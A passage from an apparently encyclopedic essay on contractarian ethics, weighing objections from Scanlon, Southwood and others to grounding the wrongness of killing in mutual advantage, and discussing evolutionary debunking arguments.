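As a reply to the wrong-reason objection, however, it confuses a person's motive with what makes the act wrong. If a violinist kills a colleague, his feeling nothing for her does not make the killing any less wrong. Gauthier also holds that people who accept and follow a moral principle are "morally transformed", so they keep to it even when they lose by doing so. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that calculation alone can change people this much. Even if it can, the transformation begins with cooperation, and the Purples and Greens have never cooperated.

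### Should ordinary morality change instead?

Another reply is that the intuition about reasons is mistaken. Gauthier told readers to trust theory over intuition when his theory left out severely disabled people, and he could give the same advice here. Scanlon agrees that even judgements that seem clearly true are open to revision. A theory might explain so much about right and wrong, and give such good reasons to take morality seriously, that people should change their minds about particular cases. But a conflict between a theory and a firm judgement can also be a reason to change or reject the theory.

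Contractarianism deserves some trust. It explains promises and property rather well, and Carlsmith thinks reputation and reciprocity play a larger part in everyday moral life than philosophers usually admit. But a person who stopped believing that a victim's life is a reason not to kill would have to change much more than that one opinion. For example, a victim's widow would not regard it as an apology if the killer told her he was sorry he had misjudged the advantages of restraint.

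Rules also do more than influence behaviour. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, argues that a principle against torture would remain important in a society where nobody was tempted to torture, because it expresses the status its members give to persons. A rule that exists only to secure cooperation would have no purpose there. Carlsmith suggests calling what Gauthier describes "cooperation" and keeping it separate from morality. This loses very little, because people would keep all of Gauthier's reasons to cooperate and could still believe that beating a homeless man is wrong because of what it does to him.

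### A contract for part of morality

Scanlon avoids some of these problems by limiting his theory to what people owe to each other, which he treats as one part of morality. He has written elsewhere that the pain of animals gives us reason to prevent and relieve it, and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault, even though it isn't a ground for rejecting principles under his theory. Torturing a deer for fun can therefore be wrong even if the deer has no place in the contract.

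A contractarian with modest aims could argue that agreements for mutual advantage explain property and trade, while the ban on killing rests on the victims' sentience or personhood, much as Hume appealed to separate duties of humanity. Anyone who wants to derive all of morality from self-interest can't give either reply.

Anyone who accepts it must explain which part takes priority. Suppose a mutually beneficial treaty with a third island required the Purples to join an attack on the Greens. Under the treaty they should fight, but the Greens' lives are a reason to refuse. If the Greens have a right to live that no treaty between other people can remove, as Benbaji and Statman would say, that right limits which agreements are binding. In that case, mutual advantage can settle many questions, but not whether to kill people who have agreed to nothing.

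### Does it matter where the rule came from?

Suppose researchers proved that people came to condemn killing because groups that condemned it cooperated better. Some might take this to discredit the rule, using what philosophers call a debunking argument. If people would have believed that killing is wrong whether or not it is, because the belief was useful, then their belief is poor evidence that killing is wrong. Eyesight also evolved because it was useful, but the argument doesn't discredit eyesight, since seeing a leopard is useful because there is a leopard there. Believing that killing is wrong, however, could help a group cooperate even if nothing were right or wrong.

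Contractarians have a good answer to this. If wrong acts are those that mutually beneficial rules forbid, then a process that favours such rules will tend to produce correct moral beliefs. The history then supports the rule against killing on a contractarian view, but may cast doubt on it for someone who thinks wrongness has nothing to do with usefulness. A person needs some view about what makes killing wrong before the history can support the rule or cast doubt on it, so the history can't show which view is right.

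Even a contractarian should be careful with this support, because real agreements are often unfair. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that morality arises when the members of a group reach an implicit understanding about how to treat each other. Southwood objects that basing morality on actual agreements makes it arbitrary and inconsistent. Separately, in *Contractualism and radical pluralism*, Southwood warns that a contract modelled too closely on the world as it is can make concessions to injustice. The same history could have produced both a ban on killing neighbours and a custom of raiding strangers. Anyone who takes that history as support for the ban needs a further reason not to take it as support for the raids.

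The debunking argument also applies to indifference. If people ignore the deaths of outsiders because outsiders were never useful to them, their indifference is no evidence that those deaths don't matter. Concern for people who will never be useful is harder to debunk this way, because the benefits of cooperation don't explain it well. Some other explanation might discredit it, perhaps that it is a side effect of parents' feelings for their children, but that would need separate evidence.
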